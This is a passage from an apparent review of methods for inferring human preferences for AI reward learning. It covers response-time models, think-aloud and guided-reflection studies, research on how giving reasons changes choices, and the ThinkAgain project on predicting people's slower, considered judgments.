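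In their example, a person repeatedly chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery with a 1 in 20 chance of paying 20. Her appetite for risk varies, and she takes the sure payment 60 per cent of the time. The sure payment is better by at most 0.83 units of utility, but the lottery can be better by as much as 2.31. On average, the lottery is better by about 0.05. An observer who assumed that the noise was symmetric would conclude that she prefers the sure payment.

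The example holds the utility of receiving 1 constant across occasions. If we hold the utility of receiving 20 constant instead, her choices stay the same, but the sure payment comes out ahead on average, also by about 0.05. So we can't say which option she prefers on average without a way to fix the scale of utility from one occasion to the next.

Response times can solve this problem if we make one assumption, that people answer faster when the gap in utility at the moment of choice is larger. The observer doesn't have to know how much faster. There is good evidence for this pattern. Psychologists have found that people take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close, and longer to choose between colours they like about equally. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note, the pattern looks odd to an economist, because it means people spend the most time on the choices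 where they have least to gain.

Let p be the share of occasions on which the person picks x. Let F_x(t) be the share of her choices of x that she makes within time t, and F_y(t) the same for y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if

p × F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_y(t) for every t,

then x has at least as high an average utility as y in every model that fits the data and satisfies the assumption about speed. If the inequality is strict at some t, x has a strictly higher average utility.

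Suppose Maya chooses between x and y 100 times and picks x 60 times. She prefers x if, for every time limit, she picks x at least as often as y among the answers she gives within that limit. If x leads by 10 to 4 within one second and by 35 to 20 within two, and never falls behind, she passes this test. If y leads by 12 to 5 within one second, she fails it even though the final count is the same. Her quick choices of y suggest that when she favours y, she favours it strongly.

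The proof works because each deadline corresponds to a size of gap. The average gap in favour of x equals

∫ [P(gap > s) − P(gap < −s)] ds, over all s from 0 upwards.

Answers given before an early deadline are those with large gaps, so if x leads at every deadline, no part of this sum is negative. In the lottery example, the lottery leads among the fastest answers but the sure payment leads overall. Neither leads at every deadline, so the test is inconclusive.

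Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that the test always finds the right ranking when the usual assumption holds that symmetric noise generated the data, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The same is true for data from drift-diffusion models. With a fixed drift and fixed thresholds, however, the decision time doesn't depend on which option wins, so the times add no information about which option the person prefers, and the test reduces to checking which one she picks more often. But in many experiments with objectively correct answers, people's mistakes are slower than their correct responses, which such a model cannot reproduce.

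Two further theorems concern choices the observer has never seen. If the noise is symmetric, and Maya is slow to pick snack z over x but quick to pick z over y, then she prefers x to y. Her times vary from one choice to the next, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues worked out which times to compare. If she picks z over x in 80 per cent of trials, the right measure is the time by which she has made a quarter (0.2/0.8) of those choices of z, rather than their mean or median time.

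If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, we can even use the times to predict how often she would choose x over y. Suppose she picks x over z 90 per cent of the time and y over z 75 per cent of the time. The prediction depends on the time by which she has made 1/(2 × 0.75), or two thirds, of her choices of y over z. If she has made 80 per cent of her choices of x over z by then, she will pick x over y with probability 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent.

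These theorems are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot identify what someone wants, because they assume that at each moment the person picks the option with the higher utility. Someone who always picked the worse option, and picked it faster the worse it was, would produce the same choices and times as someone with the opposite ranking who always picked the better one. The theorems also concern whole distributions of times, so an observer needs many answers to the same question, either from one person or from a group whose average preference the observer wants to know.

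### Fitting reward functions to choices and times

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the ratio of mean choice to mean time to find a person's favourite option quickly. In a *linear bandit*, the utility of each option is a weighted sum of its known features, and a program decides which questions to ask. Their program could ask questions until it had used a fixed amount of the person's time. It estimated v/a for each pair of options from the ratio, then found the weights by ordinary linear regression. They compared this with the usual method, which fits the Bradley-Terry model to the choices alone.

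Response times help most when preferences are strong. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips look identical, but a customer who skips at once probably dislikes the product more than one who hesitates. Their formulas for the precision of the two methods imply that, with a threshold of 1, one answer with its time is as informative as about seven answers without times when v is 2, and about 34 when v is 3. The time adds no information when v is zero.

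To test the method, they fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person in three sets of choices and times recorded from real people, then used the fitted models to simulate answers to the program's questions. In one set, 42 people chose between gambles on pairs of foods, and in another, 31 people compared 17 snacks with a reference snack. On all three sets, using times led to fewer wrong guesses about the favourite than using choices alone. Including the non-decision time in the measured times made almost no difference.

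These answers and response times came from a simulation with realistic settings. The simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the result shows how much response times would help if the model were right. Li and colleagues note that reliable times may be hard to get from online workers whose attention wanders.

Their method needs several answers to each question, because it divides one average by another. The data for training large AI systems often contain only one answer per question. A program could instead learn to predict the mean time for each question from its content, but then any error in the predicted time causes an error in the estimated preference. If the predicted time is 10 per cent too long, the estimated v is 9 per cent too low.

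Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, reduced this problem with a different *loss*, the measure of error that a program minimises as it learns. Let Y be the choice, T the observed time, t the predicted mean time, r₀ a rough first estimate of v, and r the final estimate. With the threshold set to 1, the simple loss is the average of (Y − r × t)². Theirs is the average of

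(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)².

The added term largely cancels the error in t. If t is 10 per cent too long and r₀ is 10 per cent too high, the final estimate is less than 1 per cent too high. The remaining error is roughly the product of the two original errors, so both can be fairly large without affecting the estimate much.

Sawarni and colleagues compared their loss with the simple one and with the standard loss that uses only choices. They prove that, as preferences get stronger, the error from choices alone grows exponentially, while the error with their loss grows much more slowly. In their experiments, their loss also gave more accurate estimates than the other two with linear reward functions, with neural networks, and on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 examples of images generated from text. But they simulated every response time. Even for Pick-a-Pic, they generated both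 the choices and the times from differences between the scores that a program called PickScore gave the images. They mention that with written material the non-decision time may depend on the text, which matters because a long answer takes longer to read whatever the rater thinks of it.

### Times from people who rate AI answers

The time taken to choose depends on the rater's speed and the question's complexity as well as on reading time. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by the same rater, and uses only the order of those times.

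Suppose a rater makes three comparisons, in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. The program ranks them from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison with a strength of zero at the bottom. It then looks for a reward function that makes this ranking probable, so the quickest comparison should have the largest gap in reward and all three gaps should favour the answer the rater chose. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, so the program can mix comparisons that have times with others that don't.

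In simulations, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of the Bradley-Terry baseline with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Another method calculated strength of preference directly from the times, using a formula like the one that had generated much of the data. It did worse than the baseline, which ignored times, because it did not account for differences in speed between simulated raters.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested the method on real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 online workers compared language-model answers. They found that response time was not a useful sign of preference strength, even when they grouped the comparisons by rater and text length. The method did work when they instead measured strength by how far four raters agreed about a comparison, which raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over the baseline. Asking raters whether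 their preference was slight or clear gave a gain of 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times failed because the workers also had to rate several qualities of each answer and justify their decisions, which took time unrelated to how strongly they felt. A simpler task might give better results, but raters of AI answers often spend much of their time reading long texts and checking facts, which the drift-diffusion model leaves out. Choosing between snacks requires little of either, so the model's success in snack experiments is weak evidence that it would work for comparing two essays.

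### People with different preferences

Developers usually pool comparisons from many anonymous raters and fit one reward function to them. When raters differ, this function can misrepresent their average preference. Suppose 70 per cent of them mildly prefer x, with v = 1, the other 30 per cent strongly prefer y, with v = −3, and everyone has a threshold of 1. The average v is −0.2, so y has the higher average utility, but the raters choose x in 62 per cent of comparisons. Dividing the group's mean choice by its mean time also gives the wrong sign, +0.37, because the ratio equals v/a only when everyone has the same v.

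Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found a way to recover the average v. They weight each answer according to its response time, count it as positive for x and negative for y, and take the mean. They prove that exactly one smooth weighting makes the expected value of this mean equal the average v, whatever the mix of people. With a threshold of 1, an answer given in 0.2 seconds has a weight of about 4, one in 0.5 seconds about 1, and one in 1 second about 0.16. Each person needs to answer only once, and nobody has to record who they are. The method also estimates the threshold from the response times, mostly from the fastest ones.

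This method assumes that everyone has the same threshold. The models that Li and colleagues fitted to the 42 people in the food experiment had thresholds ranging from 0.7 to 2.5. If v = 2 for everyone, the least cautious person would take 0.32 seconds on average and the most cautious 1.23 seconds. Assuming a common threshold would make the least cautious person seem to care far more than the most cautious, so impulsive people would have more influence on the result than careful ones. An accidental click soon after the question appeared would count as an intense preference. Raters who knew about the weighting could also increase their influence by answering faster. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary and discuss possible adjustments.

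In simulations where the threshold was the same for everyone, the new method's error kept shrinking as data was added, while the error of the Bradley-Terry baseline levelled off above zero. Another test used real decision times, from 98 people who made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later, to estimate how people on average weigh the size of a reward against the delay. The measure of success was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have exactly the same proportions. With 5,000 answers, the new method reached about 0.998, and the baseline levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994.

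This is a small improvement on a baseline that was already close, in a problem with only two weights. The true average was unknown, so Echenique and colleagues built their target by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and averaging the results. The test therefore shows that anonymous response times can partly replace knowing who made which choice, but not that they recover how strongly people feel.

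In the same month, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied how a system could adapt to a new person. They gave a language model a few examples of someone's choices and had it predict the next one, without retraining it. They prove that a simplified version of such a model, given choices alone, makes wrong predictions for some new people however many examples it has, and that adding the time taken to make each choice removes this error. They describe this as a fundamental limit of choices, but the simplified model seems to be the cause, because under their assumptions ordinary logistic regression would recover a new person's weights from enough choices.

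Their experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Adding response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69.4 to 87.5 per cent for simulated people unlike those in training, but lowered it slightly, from 92.5 to 90.5 per cent, for people like those in training. They also used real choices and response times from the 42 people in the food experiment, and kept some of those people out of training to serve as newcomers.

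| Examples from each newcomer | Accuracy from choices | Accuracy from choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

This is the best of these results for response times, because the times were real and Sun and colleagues checked the predictions against people's actual choices. But it is only one experiment with few participants, and its questions about food take little reading.

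### Present preferences and longer thought

All these methods estimate what people prefer given their current beliefs. If Fred is sure of his wrong guess, he will ask for box A at once, and a program that inferred strength of preference from speed would estimate that he strongly prefers the empty box, a larger error than it would make from his choice alone. The theorems that predict choices between options nobody has yet compared are limited in the same way, because they also predict what a person would choose with her current beliefs.

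The drift-diffusion model does allow one modest prediction about what more time would do. Suppose Maya has v = 0.5 and a threshold of 1, so she picks x 73 per cent of the time. If she raised her threshold to 3, she would pick x 95 per cent of the time and take about 5.4 seconds instead of 0.9. This corrects for haste but keeps v the same, so a more careful Maya more reliably picks the snack she already prefers and never learns anything that would make her prefer the other one. If she used the extra seconds to read the ingredients and found something she was allergic to, v would change, and we could not have predicted that from her earlier choice times.

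The model also assumes that v exists before she starts to compare. That is reasonable when she is choosing between snacks, but less so when she is deciding which of two relatives to care for. She may take weeks because both matter enormously to her and she has not yet ranked them. If we treated slow answers as weak preferences, we would conclude that she hardly minds which one she chooses.

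## Inferring preferences from spoken reasoning and guided reflection

If the woman deciding which relative to care for thought aloud, an observer could probably tell whether she hardly minded which one she chose or was torn between them. Speech can also reveal beliefs, which usually can't be inferred from choices and response times. Fred's muttering about the heavier box, for example, would have revealed what he believed.

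People often give mistaken accounts of their own choices, and talking about a choice can change it. Both problems depend largely on what the researcher asks people to say.

### Voicing thoughts and explaining them

In the *think-aloud method*, a researcher asks someone to say whatever passes through her mind while she does a task. Many psychologists dismissed these reports as introspection, which they thought useful for suggesting ideas but worthless for testing them. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defended the reports with a theory that people can report whatever they are attending to at that moment, because it is in their short-term memory. According to the theory, people who are asked about something they never attended to have to infer the answer, and may infer it wrongly.

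Ericsson and Simon's theory sorts speech into three levels by how much extra work it takes. At Level 1, the speaker says something that is already in words, such as a digit she is carrying in a sum. At Level 2, she finds words for something that wasn't verbal, such as an image. At Level 3, she has to select or infer what to say, as when someone asks for her motives. They predicted that only Level 3 would change the course of the speaker's thinking.

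Mental arithmetic shows the difference between thinking aloud and explaining a method. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), Ericsson and Simon give the example of someone multiplying 24 by 36, who might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". A listener who knows arithmetic can tell from these fragments that she multiplied 24 by 6 and then by 30. If the researcher had asked her to explain her method, she would have spoken in sentences and corrected herself for the listener's benefit. She might also have switched to a tidier method because it was easier to describe.

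An audience can have the same effect, and it can also give people a reason to keep quiet. A chess player who thought aloud during a match would help her opponent, so the psychologist Adriaan de Groot gave players positions from unfamiliar games and had them choose a move with no opponent present. Similarly, the woman playing poker against Bob could tell a researcher whether she wanted his money or his affection, but she couldn't say so in front of Bob.

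In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the prediction in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The studies compared people who spoke as they worked with people who did the same task in silence. Thinking aloud made no detectable difference to performance (r = −0.03), but describing or explaining one's thoughts did. On average, people who explained their thoughts performed better than those who stayed silent. Every kind of speaking tended to slow people down, so researchers can't assume that people who speak while choosing take as long as they would in silence.

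This is good evidence that thinking aloud has little effect on problem-solving. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because performance here means getting the right answer. Thinking aloud might change which holiday people choose even if it doesn't change how many puzzles they solve.

### Transcribing and coding at scale

Think-aloud studies went out of fashion in cognitive science largely because researchers had to transcribe and code every recording by hand, which limited classic studies to one or a few participants. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated both steps. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 5, 5 and 6, for example, a player might say that 4 times 6 is 24 and that adding 5 minus 5 leaves it unchanged.

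A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each transcript into a graph of the player's search. Each point on the graph is a set of numbers she still had available, and each line is a calculation she considered. Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand for comparison, and the 50 took each of them an average of eight and a quarter hours. At that pace, coding all 4,947 usable attempts would have taken 816 hours. Claude did it in under two hours for 74 dollars. Its graphs matched the researchers' graphs less closely than the researchers' matched each other, but Claude's graphs usually looked sensible.

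Getting people to talk was harder. The researchers discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 recorded attempts because the player had said nothing relevant. Another 60 people, who were not told to speak, solved 53 per cent of their problems, compared with 49 per cent for people thinking aloud on the same problems. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). Thinking aloud added about seven seconds to attempts that lasted around two minutes.

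The graphs also showed why people failed. Some problems require division, and 47 per cent of the players who got those problems wrong never tried it. Similar information would help with preferences, because someone who never thought of an option hasn't rejected it. A latent-budget model has to estimate from many moves how far ahead a person looked, whereas a person may mention the distant exit in a transcript. But everyone in this experiment was trying to make 24, so it didn't test whether speech reveals what people want. Arithmetic is also unusually easy to code, because a program can check that 4 × 6 is 24 but not what someone meant by "I suppose the beach would be nice".

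### Decision models from spoken reasoning

Xie, Jagadish and colleagues came closer to studying preferences in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, published in May 2026. They asked whether spoken reasoning helps to identify how people decide when their choices alone fit several explanations. They used recordings of 72 people who reasoned aloud before each of 19 choices between two risky options. The choices were based on a 1979 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who used such problems to show that people depart from the standard theory of rational choice.

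Suppose a woman chooses a certain 3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. She may have worked out that the gamble is worth 3,200 on average and decided that an extra 200 wasn't worth the risk, in which case she would probably gamble if the prize were 10,000. Or she may have a rule of never giving up a sure thing, in which case she wouldn't. Her choice fits both explanations, but what she says while choosing might fit only one.

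The researchers had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write short programs that take the two options as input and predict the choice. After each round, they showed it the best program so far and asked for a better one. For each person, they ran the search both with her choices alone and with her choices and her spoken reasoning. They kept ten of her 19 choices out of the prompts and used them for scoring. The score was the Bayesian information criterion,

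BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L),

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n the number of choices, and L the probability that the program gives to the choices the person actually made. Lower scores are better. With ten choices, each extra parameter adds 2.3 to the score, so it is worth having only if it makes the observed choices more than about three times as probable.

Adding the spoken reasoning improved the score for 43 of the 72 people (59.7 per cent), and the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.001). The researchers sorted most of the programs into three families. *Integrated utility* programs combine each option's gains, losses and probabilities into a value before comparing the options, *explicit comparators* calculate the difference between the options' utilities directly, and *rule-based* programs apply conditions such as "if one option is certain, take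 it". For 69.4 per cent of people, the best program with speech belonged to a different family from the best program without it. The most common shift was from explicit comparators to integrated utility.

The improvement in prediction is encouraging, but the search used the ten scoring choices to decide which programs to keep. The researchers then reported the best of ten searches for each person. Both versions had this advantage, so the comparison between them may still be fair, but neither score shows how well the programs would predict new choices. Xie and colleagues also don't report what happens if the language model receives someone else's spoken reasoning. If that helped just as much, the benefit would come from human reasoning about gambles in general, not from the person's own thoughts.

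The change of family is harder to interpret. With so few choices per person, two searches that both ignored speech might often end in different families by chance, and the paper doesn't report how often this happens. A new family also doesn't always mean a new preference. A program that values each option and then compares them makes the same choices as one that calculates the difference directly, if both use the same utilities. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, speech may have narrowed down the planner without changing the estimated reward function. To show that speech improves estimates of what people want, a researcher would have to compare the inferred utilities with independent evidence of people's preferences.

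### A reward function made from a conversation

Guided reflection is meant to influence a participant's thinking, whereas a researcher running a think-aloud study tries not to. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) starts from the view that people facing an unfamiliar question often have to construct a preference. The paper's system helps a user do this through a conversation with a language model, then uses the conversation as that user's reward function.

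In their main experiment, 21 people judged whether a simulated farm worker behaved respectfully. Four workers each own a quarter of a small grid of apples and garbage. The worker being judged, shown in blue, moves around the grid and earns rewards for picking apples. It can also collect garbage, but earns nothing for it. The system sorts recordings of the blue worker into groups of similar behaviour, then shows each participant a typical recording from each group. The participant says whether the behaviour is respectful and why.

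The language model, GPT-3.5, then guesses which features she is using and suggests others she might consider. If she has objected to the worker entering other people's orchards, for example, it might ask whether it matters to her that the worker collected garbage there. Nadia answers yes or no. If the exchange changes her idea of respect, she can judge the recordings again.

Next, the system looks for a recording it can't classify. It gives the language model the whole conversation and a text description of a new recording, and reads off the probabilities p and q that the model assigns to the words "respectful" and "disrespectful". Its uncertainty is

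U = 1 − |p − q|.

A recording with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, while one with 0.95 and 0.05 has an uncertainty of 0.1. The system shows Nadia the recording with the highest uncertainty and adds her verdict and explanation to the conversation. The language model with this conversation in its prompt is then her reward function. It gives a recording a reward of 1 if "respectful" is the more probable word and 0 otherwise.

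After the conversation, participants labelled 50 recordings, and the researchers tested the reward functions on 20 that had not been used to build them. Nine other people did the same for dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. The table compares the system with a version that used examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on plain labels. The farm scores average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

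| Source of the reward function | Farm | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 labels from the same person | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue was clearly better than explanations alone on the farm (p = 0.002) and probably better for the car (p = 0.05), although nine people are too few to measure the gain precisely. Compared with the networks, it did best where people disagreed most. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair used the same set. For the car, where people agreed more, 30 plain labels per person worked much better than the conversation. At the participants' average pace, 30 labels would take about seven minutes, while the conversation took more than 18. A current model might make better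 use of the conversation than GPT-3.5 did.

Participants labelled the test recordings after talking to the system, which makes it difficult to say what the dialogue achieved. In interviews, several said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Suppose Nadia had never thought about garbage until the language model mentioned it, and then began to take it into account. The version with dialogue would predict her labels better because the transcript records the suggestion that changed them, even if the version without dialogue described her earlier view perfectly.

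Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences. Their results support this, but are equally consistent with people having learned some of the predicted preferences from the system. Collecting labels both before and after the conversation would help separate the two explanations. Comparing these participants with a group that reflected without a language model's suggestions would show how much the suggestions matter.

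### When giving reasons changes the choice

Giving reasons can change what people choose, even without suggestions from anyone else. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that experts at *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Among students who simply rated the jams, the correlation with the experts was 0.55. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed with the experts less. In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Students who analysed their reasons and students who rated every attribute of every course both made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did.

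Wilson and Schooler explain the two effects differently. Analysing reasons can draw attention to unimportant features, while rating many attributes can make the options seem more alike. But agreement with experts is a poor test of preference, because a student who likes the 44th-ranked jam best isn't making a mistake.

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged this problem and measured the choosers' own later satisfaction instead. They showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Half wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. The experimenter threw the reasons in the bin so that nobody would feel bound by them. Each student rated the posters and then, alone in the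 room, picked one to take home. About three weeks later, another experimenter phoned each student to ask whether she had hung up her poster, planned to keep it, and still liked it.

| | Gave no reasons | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Monet or the Van Gogh | 95% | 64% |
| Later satisfaction, all students | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| Later satisfaction, less art education | +0.21 | −0.54 |
| Later satisfaction, more art education | +0.14 | −0.02 |

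The satisfaction scores are in standardised units, with zero as the average. Wilson and colleagues think it is hard to say what is good about a Monet but easy to say what is funny about a cat. The students' notes support this. The students listed about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and their ratings closely followed those reasons. On this account, the reasons faded over the next few weeks, the students' usual taste returned, and some of them regretted their choice.

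On this account, students who gave reasons and still chose an art poster should have been as happy as anyone, but they scored −0.10, while those who chose an art poster without giving reasons scored +0.23. The groups are too small to settle the matter. Only six of the students reached by telephone had given reasons and taken a humorous poster. The difference between students with more and less art education also wasn't statistically reliable.

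The poster experiment repeats the main finding of the jam experiment with a better measure, but both are small and more than thirty years old. A related claim, that people make better complex decisions when distracted than when deliberating, became well known in the 2000s but has a poor record. In a typical consumer choice experiment of this type, one group gets time to think about several cars while another does a word puzzle. *On making the right choice* reports that attempts to replicate the advantage of distraction had mixed results. That is a reason not to generalise from the findings about giving reasons to all careful thought, though it doesn't refute those findings, which concern a different instruction. Wilson and colleagues themselves warn against generalising this way. They note that people who attend to their feelings without explaining them don't show the same disruption, and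 that someone asked about a can opener would probably give the real reasons for liking it.

These results are compatible with Fox and colleagues' finding that explaining improves performance. When a problem has a right answer, the steps a person can state are often the ones that matter, so having to state them makes her more careful. But what she can say about a painting may have little to do with why she likes it.

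### Reasons given afterwards

Reasons that people give only after choosing can't affect the choice, but they might not explain it either. Ericsson and Simon discuss a 1977 finding by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people who explained their past behaviour were no better than observers at identifying what had influenced it. When people were asked for a motive they had never attended to, they had to infer one, much as an observer would.

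Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, asked shoppers to explain choices they hadn't made. The shoppers compared two jams or two teas and picked one. The researchers then secretly swapped the samples, so when shoppers tried their choice again and explained why they preferred it, they were sampling the one they had turned down. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the options were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

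These shoppers' reasons weren't evidence of why they had chosen a jam, because the reasons were about the jam they had rejected. What they said about that jam may still have been true, and some of them may hardly have cared which one they got. A developer who asks raters to justify their comparisons of AI answers could have the same problem. A rater might pick an answer for its confident tone but cite its accuracy when asked why. A system trained on that justification would learn what raters consider a good reason, which may be worth knowing, but not what decided the comparison.

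### Which records are evidence of a preference

The best verbal evidence of an existing preference is what someone says while choosing, when nobody has asked her to justify herself and she has no audience to persuade. It is particularly useful for finding out what she believed and which options she considered. It still requires interpretation, because speech is behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to it. An observer has to assume that her words have their usual meaning and are related to her choice. Ericsson and Simon suggest a way to check the second assumption. Someone who immediately names particular subgoals that fit the rest of her behaviour probably remembers using them to solve a problem, whereas someone who only agrees that she used subgoals may be guessing. Similarly, "that one has no smoke alarm", said just before she rejects a flat, is stronger evidence than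 "I care about safety".

When someone is asked for reasons before she chooses, giving them helps form her preference, and so does a guided conversation. The resulting preference may be better than the one she started with. Someone who has never thought about how a robot should treat other people's orchards may welcome a prompt, and Wilson and colleagues note that examining one's reasons could usefully weaken a racial prejudice. But a transcript of such a conversation is evidence of what she preferred by the end, after being influenced by whoever asked the questions. It doesn't show what she wanted beforehand, or what she would have wanted after talking to someone else.

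Researchers can use follow-ups, like the telephone calls about the posters, to check whether a preference formed this way lasts. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again later, for instance after they have booked the trip they discussed. In a two-week trial with eight people and 71 follow-ups, when people's trust in the answers changed, it usually fell, often because they had checked the facts in the meantime. The trial was tiny, and its users had gained new information as well as time to think. A similar follow-up with Blair and colleagues' participants, who gained no new facts about the farm, would show whether they still judged respect by the features the language model had suggested.

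## Predicting what people judge after more time

A researcher can find out what someone will think later by waiting and asking again, as Wilson and colleagues did with the posters. Doing this for every question takes too long, so it would help to predict the later answer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to do this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, using many quick answers and a few slow ones.

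They call a judgment slow if it takes careful reasoning, research or discussion with other people. One of their examples is a student who wants recommendations for video lectures. Websites base recommendations largely on clicks and likes, which take seconds. The student would rather hear from someone who had spent five hours checking a lecture's facts, but a million such evaluations would take five million hours. Likes sometimes agree with the careful evaluation, for instance when the lecture is inaudible. If a program could learn when quick judgments tend to match slow ones, it would need far fewer slow ones.

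The project also aimed to contribute to AI safety. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's slides from a 2017 workshop, describes an assistant that takes whichever action its user would most approve of after, say, five days of thought. Training it on quick approval would take less time and might work at first, but Evans expects the results to eventually diverge from what the user would approve of on reflection.

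### The ThinkAgain data

The researchers collected answers through a web app called ThinkAgain. The app offered three games, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a page by Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with Oxford University.

The first game used *Fermi estimation*, working out a rough figure from things one already knows. Players judged statements such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms" without looking anything up. In the second, they judged claims by American politicians and journalists, taken from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and could search the web. In both games, players gave the probability that the statement was true. They had 15 seconds for a first answer to a Fermi question, another 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. For political claims, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

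In the third game, machine-learning researchers judged how useful a paper was for their own work. Only this game was about preferences, and too few volunteers played it for the data to be usable. The questions in the other two games have correct answers, so they mainly test how well a program predicts people's judgments about facts.

The final data contained 18,577 answers to Fermi questions from 619 people and 7,974 answers about political claims from 594 people. Half of the players in each game answered five questions or fewer.

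In an earlier pilot with paid online workers, the mean of the quickest answers in the Fermi game was 59 per cent accurate, and the mean of the slowest was 79 per cent accurate. For political claims, accuracy rose only from 56 to 65 per cent. Few people changed sides. In each of the first two extensions of time, 11 to 13 per cent of answers crossed the 50 per cent line, and in the last, 5 or 6 per cent did.

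People also became more confident, sometimes by more than their accuracy justified. If a player moves from 50 per cent to 90 per cent on every claim she thinks is true, and two thirds of those claims are true, her average squared error rises from 0.25 to about 0.28, because the added error on the false claims outweighs the reduction on the true ones. With more time, squared error in the pilot tended to fall on Fermi questions but rise on political claims.

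### What the programs could predict

In the main study, the programs had to predict a particular person's slow answer to a particular question. Their score was the average of

(slow answer − predicted answer)²

over answers that the researchers had held back. To imitate a project that could afford few slow answers, the researchers also removed up to 97 per cent of the slow answers from the training data.

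Three of the programs used *collaborative filtering*, which film sites use to predict a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. The simplest looked for the players most similar to the one whose answers it was predicting. Another, based on singular value decomposition, summarised each player and question with a few numbers, and the third used a neural network to do something similar. A variant of the network assumed that answers change steadily over time. The last program, a hierarchical regression, pooled everyone's answers to a question and fitted a trend over time, ignoring who gave each answer and the question's content.

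The table shows the errors, with lower numbers being better. The last two rows are benchmarks that had access to the correct answers.

| Method | Political claims, all slow answers | Political claims, 3% of slow answers | Fermi, all slow answers | Fermi, 3% of slow answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Similar players | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
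| Singular value decomposition | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Neural network, steady change | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Predict the truth with certainty | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Predict the usual answer, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The Fermi results give the idea some support. With only 3 per cent of the slow answers, the best program kept about two thirds of its advantage over always predicting 50 per cent. For political claims, removing slow answers also made the predictions only a little worse, but even with all of them the best program had reduced the error by only a tenth.

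Predicting the truth with certainty did worse than always predicting 50 per cent, because people hedge. If someone gives a true claim a probability of 0.6, a prediction of 1 has a squared error of 0.16 and a prediction of 0.5 has an error of 0.01. But the other benchmark, which predicted the average answer people give to true statements or to false ones, depending on the claim, beat every program on political claims. A program that could check facts would therefore have predicted these judgments better without any information about the person. Current language models are much better at this than the programs of 2018, so they would probably score better. That wouldn't show that they could predict anyone's considered preferences.

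The test was also harder than the project's aim suggests. The researchers always removed the person's middle answer to the question being predicted, and in four fifths of cases they removed her quick answer too. The programs then had to rely mostly on other people's answers and on her answers to other questions. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a person's first guess predicts her later view.

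### Why the data disappointed

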